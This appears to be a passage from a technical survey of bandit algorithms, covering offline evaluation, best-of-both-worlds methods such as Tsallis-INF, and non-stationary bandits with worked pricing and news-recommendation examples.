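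### Evaluating algorithms from logs

Li and colleagues tested these algorithms on recorded visits, not on the live site. They used a method called replay, which goes through the visits one at a time. If the algorithm picks the article that the visitor saw, the visit counts toward the results and the algorithm learns whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, replay skips the visit.

Because Yahoo picked each of K articles with equal probability, every visit has a 1/K chance of counting, regardless of the visitor or the article the algorithm picks. The visits that count are a fair sample, so their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's click rate on live traffic. With 20 articles, getting a million usable visits takes about 20 million recorded ones. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) checked replay against live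 traffic at Yahoo and found it accurate.

Replay fails if the site did not choose articles at random. Suppose a site has shown the sports article only to younger visitors and the finance article only to older ones. To test the policy "sports for everyone", replay would keep only the younger visitors and report a click rate of 8%, when the true rate across all visitors is 5%. The site could not detect this error however much more of this data it collected.

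Inverse-propensity evaluation relaxes the requirement that all articles have equal probability. It estimates a policy's value from N recorded visits as

(1/N) · Σ reward / (probability of the article shown),

where the sum covers the visits in which the policy agrees with the recorded choice. The site has to store the probability at the time of each choice, and every article that the policy might pick must have had some chance. As with the weighted estimates in clinical trials, low probabilities make the result very noisy. The same log can serve to test many policies, and the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of their number. Slivkins warns that the records often go wrong in practice, for example when a later business rule overrides the algorithm's choice and the log stores the replacement.

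These methods work best with algorithms that randomise. SquareCB and Exp4 give each choice a known probability, so their logs can help to evaluate other policies. LinUCB randomises only to break ties, but a site can add randomness by choosing at random for a share of its traffic. A trial of five push messages described in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) used LinUCB but picked 10% of messages uniformly at random. In the example with two articles, randomising 10% of traffic would lose 250 of the 7,000 clicks per 100,000 visitors. Ordinary A/B tests already randomise, and *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using their data to predict whether a contextual bandit would do better before anyone builds one.

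Replay also gives an algorithm fewer visits in which to learn about each article. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that news articles last from a few hours to two days and lose appeal as they age. If only one visit in 20 counts, an algorithm sees a twentieth as many visitors during an article's life as it would on the live site. This favours simple methods, because there is far less data for learning individual tastes. The paper suggests that this is probably why an algorithm that ignored context and closely resembled UCB won a competition based on replaying Yahoo's data.

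A live test avoids these problems. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes one in which an online shop used LinUCB to reorder the rows of recommendations on its product pages. The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of the traffic, half of which saw the usual fixed order. LinUCB's order did better on both of the shop's platforms, judged mainly by click rate. Yahoo's experiment shows that contextual bandits can be compared offline, although the paper calls this inherently infeasible. It is infeasible when the records come from a page whose order never varied.

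### A comparison on 525 datasets

Published logs with random choices are rare, so *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) made bandit problems out of 525 ordinary classification datasets and a few other datasets. Each example in a classification dataset has features, which serve as the context, and a correct label. The possible labels are the arms. The algorithm picks a label and learns only whether it was right.

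They compared five main methods:

- Greedy always picks the arm with the best prediction.
- RegCB picks the arm with the best optimistic prediction and includes LinUCB as a special case.
- Cover-NU adapts the method of Agarwal and colleagues, and explores only arms that at least one of several promising policies recommends.
- Bagging imitates Thompson sampling by training several models on random resamples of the data.
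- ε-greedy sometimes picks any arm at random.

The table covers 330 datasets that the researchers did not use to choose most settings. Each entry is the number of datasets on which the row's method did significantly better than the column's method, minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

| | Greedy | Cover-NU | Bagging | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | 7 | 26 | 49 | 68 |
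| Greedy | – | 10 | 50 | 54 |
| Cover-NU | −10 | – | 22 | 57 |

RegCB did best, but the greedy algorithm, which never explores on purpose, came a close second. Methods designed for the worst case often explored too much on easy problems.

This result depends on how losses are coded and how each algorithm's settings are chosen. In the table, a right answer had a loss of −1 and a wrong one a loss of 0. With losses of 0 and 1 instead, RegCB's lead over greedy grew from 7 to 64. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the first coding helps because algorithms then start by predicting that any answer is wrong, which is usually true early on. When they chose the best settings separately for each dataset, Cover-NU came first, although it had the most settings to choose from.

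The datasets also differ from a news site's data. Of the 525 datasets, 404 had only two arms, and more than two thirds had at most 1,000 examples. On the 36 test datasets with at least ten arms, greedy's significant losses to Cover-NU outnumbered its significant wins by four. All the data were stationary, so the comparison can't show which method handles ageing articles best.

Bietti and colleagues also used each algorithm's log to estimate the value of a policy that picks arms at random, then compared the estimate with the policy's true value. The estimates were good with logs from ε-greedy and poor with logs from greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU. The methods that earned the most reward were therefore among the worst at collecting data for later analysis.

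### When greedy play is enough

Greedy play fails easily when all visitors are alike. An article with a click rate of 8% still has a 92% chance of getting no click from its first viewer. If that happens, its estimated rate is zero, and a greedy site will never show it again once another article has had a click.

Differences between visitors can prevent this. If one article looks better for sports fans and another for investors, a greedy site shows both and keeps learning about both. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that greedy play is enough for two arms with linear rewards if contexts are diverse enough. Roughly, each arm must look better for some visitors whatever weights the player has estimated, and those visitors must differ enough to reveal any error in the weights. A constant feature like the one in Yahoo's data can break this condition, because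 one article may then look better for every visitor.

*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, under similar diversity conditions, greedy play nearly matches the best Bayesian regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. Slivkins puts that rate at order T^(1/3) at most for a fixed number of arms, ignoring logarithms. This requires a prior that allows widely varying weights.

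Nobody can be sure in advance that a website's visitors are diverse enough for greedy play to work. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* reports tests on four real datasets, where greedy play did best or tied for best on three and got stuck on the fourth. The paper proposes Greedy-First, which starts greedily and switches to an algorithm that explores if the greedy one doesn't seem to be converging. A simpler precaution is ε-greedy, whose random choices also keep the logged data useful for testing other policies.

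### Change that the features explain

Suppose the sports article has a click rate of 5% on weekdays and 10% at weekends, while the finance article always gets 7%. This breaks UCB1's stochastic assumption, because the sports article's click rate changes twice a week. If the day is one of the features, each article's click rate is constant for each kind of day and the assumption holds again. The site can then show finance on weekdays and sports at weekends, for an average click rate of 7.9% instead of the 7% from always showing finance.

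The mix of visitors can also change without causing problems, as long as each kind of visitor behaves as before. If older people arrive mostly in the evening, the sports article's overall click rate falls every night, but its rate in each age group stays the same. For the same reason, recording how ill each patient was could have prevented the false result in the clinical trial whose later patients were sicker.

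The model can only account for changes that its features describe. An article's age, for example, may explain its usual decline in popularity. But if readers lose interest because a team's star player is injured, visitors with the same features suddenly click less often, and the model's old data become misleading. The site then has the same problem as a seller whose demand changes for unknown reasons.

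Adding more features can explain more of the change, but the site then has more to learn before conditions change again. Slivkins's rule of thumb for linear policies is that the number of clicks during a stable period should be much larger than the number of arms times the number of features. If conditions stay stable for a week, a site with 1,000 visitors a day and a 2% click rate gets 140 clicks in that period. With 20 articles and six features, the product is 120, so the site has far too few clicks.

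Exp4's guarantee holds however the click rates change, but it only compares Exp4 with the best fixed policy on its list. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, ask whether an algorithm without such a list could have its average regret approach zero against every possible policy. If the click rates for each context are fixed, a single algorithm achieves this whenever any algorithm could, but no single algorithm does so if the rates can change arbitrarily.

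A site can learn about returning visitors by running a separate bandit for each person or by applying what it has learned from everybody else. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine the two methods successfully in every case when rewards are adversarial. If rewards can also change in response to the site's choices, the site needs to know in advance how quickly repeat visits will build up.

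## Payoffs that shift while the best arm stays the same

A news site can adapt to changes that its features explain. Unexplained changes can make UCB1 and Thompson sampling fail badly, even when the changes affect every arm equally. For example, if a website suddenly attracts more interested visitors, all its page designs get more sign-ups, but the best design is still the best. A player who always picked that design would have no regret, however often the overall level of sign-ups changed.

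Such shifts arise in dueling bandits, where the player picks two options each round and learns only which one won. One approach is to let two copies of an algorithm pick one option each. Suppose an option of quality u beats one of quality v with probability (1 + u − v)/2, and the two options have qualities 0.8 and 0.6. If the second copy picks the weaker option, the first copy's pick wins 60% of the time if it is the stronger option and 50% if it is the weaker. If the second copy picks the stronger option, those rates fall to 50% and 40%. The stronger option is always ten percentage points better for the first copy, but both win rates depend on the second copy's pick.

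### The shifting-means test

In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) simulate an extreme version in which the payoffs of all arms jump together between two levels while the gap Δ stays fixed.

| | Mean reward of the best arm | Mean reward of every other arm |
|---|---|---|
| High phases | 1 | 1 − Δ |
| Low phases | Δ | 0 |

High and low phases alternate, and each lasts 1.6 times as long as the one before, so a phase makes up about 38% of all rounds played by the time it ends. If an algorithm picks a worse arm throughout one of every few phases, its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zimmert and Seldin ran each algorithm 100 times for up to 10 million rounds, with various gaps and numbers of arms. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret. The shifts hardly affected Exp3 or three algorithms designed for both stochastic and adversarial rewards. The best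 of these was Tsallis-INF, Zimmert and Seldin's own algorithm.

UCB1 goes wrong, for example, when two arms have a gap of 0.1 and the phases last 1,000, 1,600 and 2,560 rounds, starting with a high phase. If we ignore noise, it plays the worse arm about 250 times in the first phase and 360 times in the second. The table shows the state at the end of the second phase.

| | Better arm | Worse arm |
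|---|---|---|
| Times played | 1,990 | 610 |
| Sample mean | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| UCB1 index | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Payoffs now rise again. Whichever arm UCB1 plays next pays well, which raises that arm's index, so UCB1 plays it again. About one time in five, this is the worse arm. The better arm's sample mean then stays at 0.44 because UCB1 has stopped playing it, and the player loses 0.1 per round for the whole phase. When payoffs fall, the worse arm still has a high average from the good rounds, and its index takes more than 2,000 further rounds to drop to the better arm's level.

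Thompson sampling has the same weakness. Its posterior is for a single fixed success rate, so it narrows with every result, even when the results come from two different rates. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) shows more generally that a player facing an opponent can lose a lot in a round without learning anything about the best arm. The information-ratio argument then fails, and the paper constructs games in which Thompson sampling has linear regret.

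Exp3 avoids this problem because it estimates each arm's total payoff over all rounds so far, including rounds in which the player picked another arm. In the example, the better arm would have returned 1,160 if played in every one of the first 2,600 rounds, and the worse arm 900. The difference is 0.1 per round at every payoff level.

Zimmert and Seldin also ran a stochastic test with fixed success rates of (1+Δ)/2 for the best arm and (1−Δ)/2 for the others. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, and the better of two versions of Tsallis-INF was close behind. UCB1 and Exp3 did much worse. Tsallis-INF's disadvantage to Thompson sampling in this test was much smaller than its advantage in the test with shifting success rates.

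### Two earlier routes

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, were the first to ask whether one algorithm could have regret of about √T against an adversary and only a power of log T on stochastic problems, without being told which kind it faces. They describe a trade-off between attack and defence, in which the player should take advantage of a weak opponent but be ready for one that looks stochastic only at first.

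Their algorithm, SAO, assumes that rewards are stochastic until a test shows otherwise. For two arms, a simplified version works as follows:

1. Pick each arm with probability ½ until their importance-weighted averages differ clearly. Let τ be the number of rounds this takes.
2. After that, pick the worse-looking arm with probability τ/(2t) in round t.
3. After each round, check that the difference between the arms is still about the same size, and that each arm's importance-weighted average is close to its sample mean. If either check fails, switch to Exp3.P for the rest of the game.

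Shifting mean payoffs would eventually make SAO switch to Exp3.P, even if the gap between the arms never changed. SAO plays the worse arm less and less often, so early rounds count for more in that arm's sample mean than in its importance-weighted average, and the two estimates diverge when payoffs shift. After the switch, the player would have only Exp3.P's √T regret guarantee.

SAO's stochastic regret is of order (K/Δ) · (log T)² · log K. The constants are also large. In the simplified version, the first step ends only when the averages differ by 24C/√t, where C is of order log T. If C is ln T, the gap is 0.1 and the horizon is 10 million rounds, the first step needs about 15 million rounds, more than the whole game. Bubeck and Slivkins call their solution a theoretical proof of concept.

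The SAPO algorithm, from Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang's *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, follows the same plan and reduces stochastic regret to the optimal order, log T. To keep regret this low, it can play the bad arms only rarely, so individual tests of those arms are often wrong. SAPO therefore switches only after on the order of log T alarms for the same arm, which makes a false switch very unlikely. It still needs to know the horizon, and its adversarial bound has an extra factor of √(log T).

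Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, start with Exp3, an adversarial algorithm, and add a small amount of forced exploration, set separately for each arm. The resulting algorithm, Exp3++, uses the extra data to estimate the gaps and reduces exploration of arms that seem clearly worse. It works without detecting whether the problem is stochastic or adversarial. Its adversarial regret bound is only twice Exp3's, but its stochastic bound was at first of order (log T)³. Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, lowered this to (log T)² by choosing the exploration rates better.

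In round t, a player with logarithmic regret picks an arm with gap Δ with probability only about 1/(Δ²t). Importance weighting therefore multiplies each result by about Δ²t, which makes the error in the arm's estimated total about as large as the best arm's lead over it. More exploration makes the estimate more reliable but adds to the regret.

### How Tsallis-INF chooses

Tsallis-INF doesn't test for an adversary, force exploration or estimate gaps. Let S(a) be an arm's total estimated shortfall, as in Exp3. In each round, the algorithm chooses the probabilities p(a) that minimize

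Σ p(a) · S(a) − (4/η) · Σ √p(a), with η = 2/√t.

The first sum is smallest if the player always picks the arm that has looked best so far. The second, called the regulariser, favours spreading the choices. With four arms, the sum of the square roots is 2 if all are equally likely and 1 if one arm is certain. Tsallis entropy is the name for a family of such measures based on powers of the probabilities. The solution is

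p(a) = 4 / (η · (S(a) − C))²,

where C is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Audibert and Bubeck's INF rule with q = 2.

If an arm falls behind by Δ per round, the player picks it in round t with probability roughly 1/(1 + Δ√t)². With Δ = 0.1, that is 0.8% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round 1,000,000. For large t, the probability is close to 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about (ln T)/Δ² plays. Each play loses Δ, so the regret is about (ln T)/Δ, which is the right order.

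The square root is essential here because the player doesn't know the gaps. Zimmert and Seldin show that, to get the right amount of exploration on stochastic problems with a power α, the regulariser has to weight each arm's term by a factor proportional to Δ^(2α−1), where Δ is the arm's gap. At α = ½ the exponent is zero, so the factor doesn't depend on the gaps. The choice of power matters less for adversarial rewards. Sébastien Bubeck's post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019) explains that any power between 0 and 1 then gives regret of order √(KT), and ½ gives the best constant.

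### The self-bounding argument

The proof of logarithmic regret doesn't require accurate estimates of the gaps. The usual analysis shows that, for any rewards, regret is at most

c · Σₜ (1/√t) · Σₐ √pₜ(a),

where c is a small constant and pₜ(a) is the average probability of picking arm a in round t. The square roots add up to at most √K in each round, which gives a bound of 2c√(KT).

That worst case requires the player to keep spreading choices over all the arms. If one arm is better than each of the others by a fixed gap in every round, spreading choices is itself a source of regret, because

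regret = Σₜ Σₐ Δ(a) · pₜ(a).

Zimmert and Seldin first refine the upper bound so that, apart from smaller terms, it includes only the worse arms. They then write the regret as twice itself minus itself, using the upper bound for the first part and the exact expression for the second. Each worse arm contributes at most

2c · √(p/t) − Δ · p

in round t. For small p the square root is larger, but the subtracted term soon catches up. The expression is never more than c²/(Δt), which it reaches at p = c²/(Δ²t). With c = 1, a gap of 0.1 and t = 10,000, the maximum is 0.001, at a probability of 1%. Adding 1/t over all rounds gives about ln T, so regret is at most of order (ln T)/Δ for each worse arm.

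This argument uses only the gaps, so the bound is the same whether the overall payoff level is fixed or jumps. The argument also applies to each copy of the algorithm in a dueling bandit. Zimmert and Seldin call the condition on the regret a self-bounding constraint and allow it to fail by a constant amount, which extends the result to rewards that an outsider has partly corrupted.

The proof assumes a single best arm because the refined bound can leave out the square-root term of only one arm. Any other best arm would keep its term, and its gap of zero would leave nothing to subtract from it. This seems to be a limitation of the proof, not the algorithm. In a simulation with one worse arm, regret fell as copies of the best arm were added.

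Having the same best arm in every round matters less than having a gap between that arm and the others that doesn't shrink as T grows. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) proves that any algorithm can have regret of order √(KT) even when one arm is best in every round. In the paper's examples, the rewards of all arms share a random term in each round and differ by amounts of order √(K/T) that stay the same from round to round. A player who saw all the rewards could compare them and quickly find the best arm, but a bandit player sees only one arm's reward per round and can't separate such a small difference from the shared noise.

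The gap must also hold in every round. Seldin and Slivkins instead consider rewards for which one arm's total eventually stays ahead by a fixed average amount per round, though the arm may earn less than others for long stretches. On such rewards, the regret of Exp3++ grows as a power of log T. Zimmert and Seldin once thought they had proved a similar result for Tsallis-INF, but they found an error and now list it as an open problem.

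### What the guarantees are worth

The table compares guarantees for the sign-up page with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Guarantee | 10,000 visitors | 1,000,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, original proof | 1,107 | 1,660 |
| Exp3 | 257 | 2,567 |
| Tsallis-INF, fixed gaps | 789 | 1,084 |
| Tsallis-INF, any rewards | 694 | 6,929 |

UCB1's figures apply only if the success rates are fixed. The third row still holds if all three rates rise and fall together. For a million visitors, its figure is also lower than UCB1's original guarantee, though a more careful proof gives UCB1's guarantee a smaller constant.

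Zimmert and Seldin get better constants for long games by reducing the noise in the estimates. They subtract ½ from the observed shortfall before dividing by the probability of picking that arm, then add ½ back to the estimate for every arm, picked or not. Suppose the player picks an arm with probability 0.2 and its shortfall is 0.4. The ordinary estimate is 2 if the player picks the arm and 0 otherwise. The new estimate is 0 if the player picks the arm and 0.5 otherwise. Both average 0.4, but the new one varies much less. The algorithm uses the new estimate only for arms whose probability isn't too low.

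With these estimates, the leading term of the stochastic bound is within a factor of 2 of the Lai–Robbins lower bound, but only when gaps are small and success rates are near one half. The leading term of the adversarial bound is within a factor of 15 of the best known lower bound, and no earlier adversarial guarantee for an unknown horizon had a smaller constant. The full stochastic bound also contains the term 28K ln T, which is more than five times as large as the leading term for the three page designs. For two pages with success rates of 5% and 4%, even the leading term is about 11 times the Lai–Robbins expression, because Tsallis-INF's bound, like UCB1's, does not account for the small variance of rare sign-ups. KL-UCB or Thompson sampling is therefore still the better choice for an owner with rare sign-ups and good reason to trust fixed rates.

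### Bad runs and adaptive adversaries

Tsallis-INF's guarantees concern only pseudo-regret. Auer and Chiang prove that no algorithm with stochastic pseudo-regret of order log T can also guarantee regret of about √T with high probability, even against an oblivious adversary.

The proof uses two arms. The first always pays ½, and the second succeeds 3/8 of the time. The game is divided into phases. The first phase lasts, say, T^0.9 rounds, and each later phase is three times as long as the one before, so the number of phases grows in proportion to log T. A player with logarithmic regret tries the second arm only order log T times in total, so in at least one phase the average number of tries doesn't grow with T. The adversary raises the second arm's success rate to 5/8 from the start of that phase.

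If the player tries the second arm 20 times in that phase, there is still about a 1% chance that seven or fewer tries succeed, which would look normal for the old rate. A player who misses the change loses ⅛ per round for the whole phase. The earlier phases, in which the first arm was better, lasted less than half as long in total, so they can't make up for this loss.

This doesn't contradict the √T bound on pseudo-regret. In most runs the player notices the change, and earns mostly from the first arm early on and mostly from the second later. The player can then earn more than either arm alone would have paid, which makes the regret negative. In the average, these runs offset the rare ones with very large regret. An adaptive adversary can prevent this by lowering the second arm's rate again as soon as the player has tried it more than a few times. Expected regret is then also far above √T.

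These results apply to any algorithm whose stochastic regret grows more slowly than (log T)². SAO's stochastic regret grows at that rate, and SAO has the stronger guarantee that SAPO and Tsallis-INF lack. A player who needs protection in every run therefore cannot avoid the extra logarithm in SAO's rate.

### Finding the best arm

A player may also want to name the best arm at the end, as in a clinical trial. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) proves that no learner can have the optimal error rate for both stochastic and adversarial rewards. The result dates from 2018, and the April 2026 version adds computer-checked proofs.

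Against an adversary, picking arms uniformly at random is optimal up to constants. It finds the best arm in a number of rounds proportional to K/Δ², where K is the number of arms and Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best. On stochastic problems, a learner can do much better by dropping bad arms early. With 100 arms, where one trails the best by 0.05 and the other 98 trail it by 0.5, K/Δ² is 40,000, while the corresponding figure for the best stochastic methods is about 800.

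An adversary can exploit a learner that drops arms early. In the second half of the game, it can pay nothing on every arm except one that the learner has hardly tried, and pay just enough on that arm to bring its total close to the leader's. Whether that arm finishes ahead or behind then depends on its payoffs in the first half, for which the learner has too little data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves the best stochastic error rate possible for a robust learner, up to logarithmic factors. This rate matches that of purely stochastic methods on some problems but is worse on others.

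Tsallis-INF isn't designed to identify the best arm. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?*, study how often the arm with the lowest estimated shortfall is the wrong one. On stochastic problems, the probability of error falls no faster than about 1/t², so doubling the number of rounds cuts a 1% probability to about 0.25% at best. With uniform play, the probability falls exponentially, and doubling the rounds would cut it from 1% to roughly 0.01%. The paper's upper bound on Tsallis-INF's error probability requires a learning rate less than half of Zimmert and Seldin's, and gets closer to 1/t² as the learning rate is lowered further.

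### Linear and combinatorial problems

*A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) extends these results to problems in which arms share information. It gives a general method for turning many adversarial algorithms into ones that also have logarithmic regret on stochastic problems. The method produced the first algorithm with regret of order log T on stochastic linear bandits and about √T on adversarial ones. It also covers contextual bandits.

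The smallest gap can make a linear bandit look much harder than it is. Suppose two options are nearly equal, but playing a third, clearly worse one reveals which of them is better. A few plays of the third may add much less regret than comparing the first two directly. The quantity c* measures the least regret needed to acquire enough information, and it can be arbitrarily smaller than one divided by the smallest gap.

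*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, November 2026) gives an algorithm with stochastic regret of order c* · log K · log T and adversarial regret of order √(dT log K), where d is the number of features. Earlier algorithms with a rate based on c* had to test for an adversary and switch. This one chooses its probabilities by a single minimization, as Tsallis-INF does. Its stochastic rate is still a factor of log K above the lower bound.

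With infinitely many options, they also need sharpness, the condition that an option's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best one. Options on a circle violate this condition because the gap shrinks faster than the distance. The gap is about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 from the best point, and about 0.00005 at a distance of 0.01. Options almost as good as the best one are then too hard to rule out, and Zhao and Tan's stochastic bound is infinite. Where the condition holds, the regret bound has an extra factor of d in the stochastic case and log T in the adversarial one.

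In a combinatorial semi-bandit, the player chooses several arms at once and sees the result of each. For example, a delivery firm picks a route and learns how long each road took. An algorithm from 2019 has regret of order log T on stochastic versions of this problem and √T on adversarial ones. But a firm that already has a decent route may not want to risk regret of order √T relative to that route while it searches for a better one.

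*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) presents DUET, an algorithm that also keeps expected regret against such a baseline to order log T. DUET mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm and doubles the learner's share when the learner's estimated results are sufficiently better than the baseline's. If the learner's own estimated regret exceeds a budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with a smaller share for the learner.

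The protection somewhat weakens the other two guarantees. Adversarial regret gains logarithmic factors, and stochastic regret grows as a power of log T instead of log T. Some extra adversarial regret is unavoidable, because an older result shows that no algorithm can always have both regret of order √T against the best option and logarithmic regret against a baseline. DUET also requires the existing rule to use every road with some minimum probability, because the rule's trips provide much of the data. If the rule never uses some road, any algorithm that always keeps its regret against the baseline logarithmic may have regret of order T/log T against the best route.

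## A seller facing changing demand (rewards that drift)

A seller of a downloadable game can charge each customer $5 or $10. Extra copies cost nothing, so all revenue is profit. Demand is weak among the first 5,000 customers, then a good review raises it for the next 5,000.

| | Price of $5 | Price of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 80% buy, $4.00 per customer | 20% buy, $2.00 per customer |
| Strong demand | 90% buy, $4.50 per customer | 70% buy, $7.00 per customer |
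| Total for 10,000 customers | $42,500 | $45,000 |

The best fixed price is $10, so a seller who earns $45,000 has no regret by the usual measure. But charging $5 at first and $10 after the review would have earned $55,000.

Dynamic regret counts this loss, because it compares the player with the best arm of each round:

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₐ μₜ(a) − E[ Σₜ μₜ(aₜ) ],

where μₜ(a) is the mean reward of arm a in round t. Dividing revenue by $10 puts rewards between 0 and 1, and always charging $10 then has a dynamic regret of 1,000. As Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out, the best fixed arm can fall behind the best arm of each round by an amount proportional to T.

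The methods in this section are for sellers who can't observe what drives demand and don't know the probability of each change. A seller who could observe the drivers could use them as features in a contextual bandit. A seller who knew the probabilities could treat the prices as restless arms with known dynamics.

### Switches and variation budgets

Without some limit on change, no algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret, as *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes. One common limit is on the number of switches, S. Mean rewards may jump S times but stay constant in between, and the best worst-case regret is then of order √(KST), apart from logarithms. The other is a variation budget V, which caps the total movement of the means:

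Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V.

The review raises the mean reward of the $10 price by 0.5 and that of the $5 price by 0.05, which uses a budget of 0.5. Demand could also use the same budget in many small steps. Besbes and colleagues prove that the best possible rate is then

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor that depends on log K. For two prices and 10,000 customers, ignoring constants, this is 464, compared with 141 for a single switch.

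The budget allows a harder pattern than one large jump. Suppose demand changes every B rounds, with the better price drawn at random each time. By the same argument as for fixed success rates, a gap of about 1/√B makes the player lose about √B per block, or T/√B in total. Each change uses about 1/√B of the budget, so T/B blocks use T/B^(3/2). The shortest blocks that V allows are about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds long, so the total loss is about V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). In the example, the construction has 11 blocks of about 930 customers and a gap of less than 0.05. If V grows in proportion to T, the unavoidable regret does too.

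### Forgetting old data

UCB1 gives the first reward as much weight as the latest, so old data can mislead it, much as they did in the clinical trial whose later patients were sicker. Discounted UCB, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor γ each round. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed it and introduced sliding-window UCB, which uses only the last τ rounds. Once the window is full, the index is

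sample mean in the window + √(ξ ln τ / n),

where n is the number of times the player picked the arm within the window and ξ is a constant slightly above ½. An arm with no plays in the window has an infinite index, so the player can't neglect it for long.

After each switch, old data can lead the player to choose the wrong arm for up to τ rounds, so S switches add at most Sτ to the regret. A shorter window reduces this loss, but the player must relearn more often which arms are bad. For fixed gaps, relearning takes on the order of ln τ plays of each worse arm per window, or (T/τ) ln τ in total. Balancing these two losses gives a window of order √(T ln T / S) and regret of order √(ST ln T). For one switch in 10,000 rounds, Garivier and Moulines's formulas give a window of 607 rounds or a discount factor of 0.9975. With that discount factor, a reward from 400 rounds ago has 37% of its original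 weight.

In one of their simulations, the first arm always succeeds 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third succeeds 40% of the time, rising to 90% between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB1 detected the improvement quickly because it had played the third arm so little that the arm's margin was still wide. But it took a very long time to return to the first arm after round 5,000, because about 2,000 plays at the higher rate kept the third arm's average high. Discounted and sliding-window UCB lost much less time than either UCB1 or Exp3.S.

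Exp3.S is a version of Exp3 that gives every arm a small share of the total weight after each round, so an arm that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly. It also works against an adversary. But for the two prices and 10,000 customers, its regret bound is over 1,300, more than the 1,000 the seller would lose by always charging $10. With a million customers, half of them in each phase, the bound is under 25,000, while the fixed price would lose 100,000.

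Besbes and colleagues' algorithm, Rexp3, restarts Exp3 at regular intervals. Within a block of B rounds, Exp3's regret against the best fixed arm is of order √B for a fixed number of arms. Playing that arm throughout the block loses at most 2B times the variation within the block, compared with playing the best arm in each round. Over T rounds with total variation V, these two losses are of order T/√B and BV, which balance when B is about (T/V)^(2/3). In the example, Rexp3 would restart every 822 customers.

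Simulations tested Rexp3 on two arms whose success rates rose and fell in opposite directions, averaging 20,000 runs for each horizon. With V = 3 and horizons of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). When V grew in proportion to √T, the measured exponent was 0.92 instead of the predicted 0.83, so the theoretical rate is only a rough guide at these horizons.

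| Algorithm | Must know | Order of regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted UCB | T and S | √(ST) · ln T, for fixed gaps |
| Sliding-window UCB | T and S | √(ST ln T), for fixed gaps |
| Exp3.S | T and S | √(KST ln(KT)) |
| Rexp3 | T and V | (K ln K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |

UCB can also handle a variation budget. Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that UCB with periodic restarts, a sliding window or discounting attains the best possible order of regret.

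### Detecting changes

A seller rarely knows S or V in advance. One alternative is to keep all the data until a statistical test suggests that demand has changed, and then restart. Small changes are harder to detect, just as small gaps between arms are. Detecting a change of 0.05 takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting a change of 0.5. According to *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, the guarantees for such methods typically assume that every change is detectable. This is a poor assumption for gradual drift.

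*On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) describes how later work removed the need to know S or V. In 2019, Yifang Chen and three co-authors published one of the first algorithms to handle both switches and drift, for contextual bandits. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo showed how to convert UCB-type algorithms for stable problems into adaptive ones. Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe's 2022 method restarts only after changes severe enough to affect regret, so it need not restart when all payoffs shift together and the best arm stays the same. *DAL* (2025) is a general framework for abrupt switches.

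Jiang and Zhao argue that these methods don't suit a seller who can charge any price within a range and whose customers differ, because the best price and its revenue then vary between customers even if demand is stable. Their algorithm, MCP-DP, instead tests a model of demand:

1. It divides time into blocks that double in length. For most customers in a block, it charges the best price according to a model fitted to test data from the previous block.
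2. It schedules test periods of different lengths, most of them at random times. During these, it raises or lowers the price by a fixed amount at random.
3. After each test period, it compares how well the old model fits the new data with how well a freshly fitted model does. If the old model is clearly worse, it restarts.

Frequent short tests detect large changes, and less frequent long tests detect small ones. MCP-DP requires the horizon as input, but not S or V. Its regret matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors for both switches and drift, although its variation budget sums squared changes in the demand model instead of changes in mean reward.

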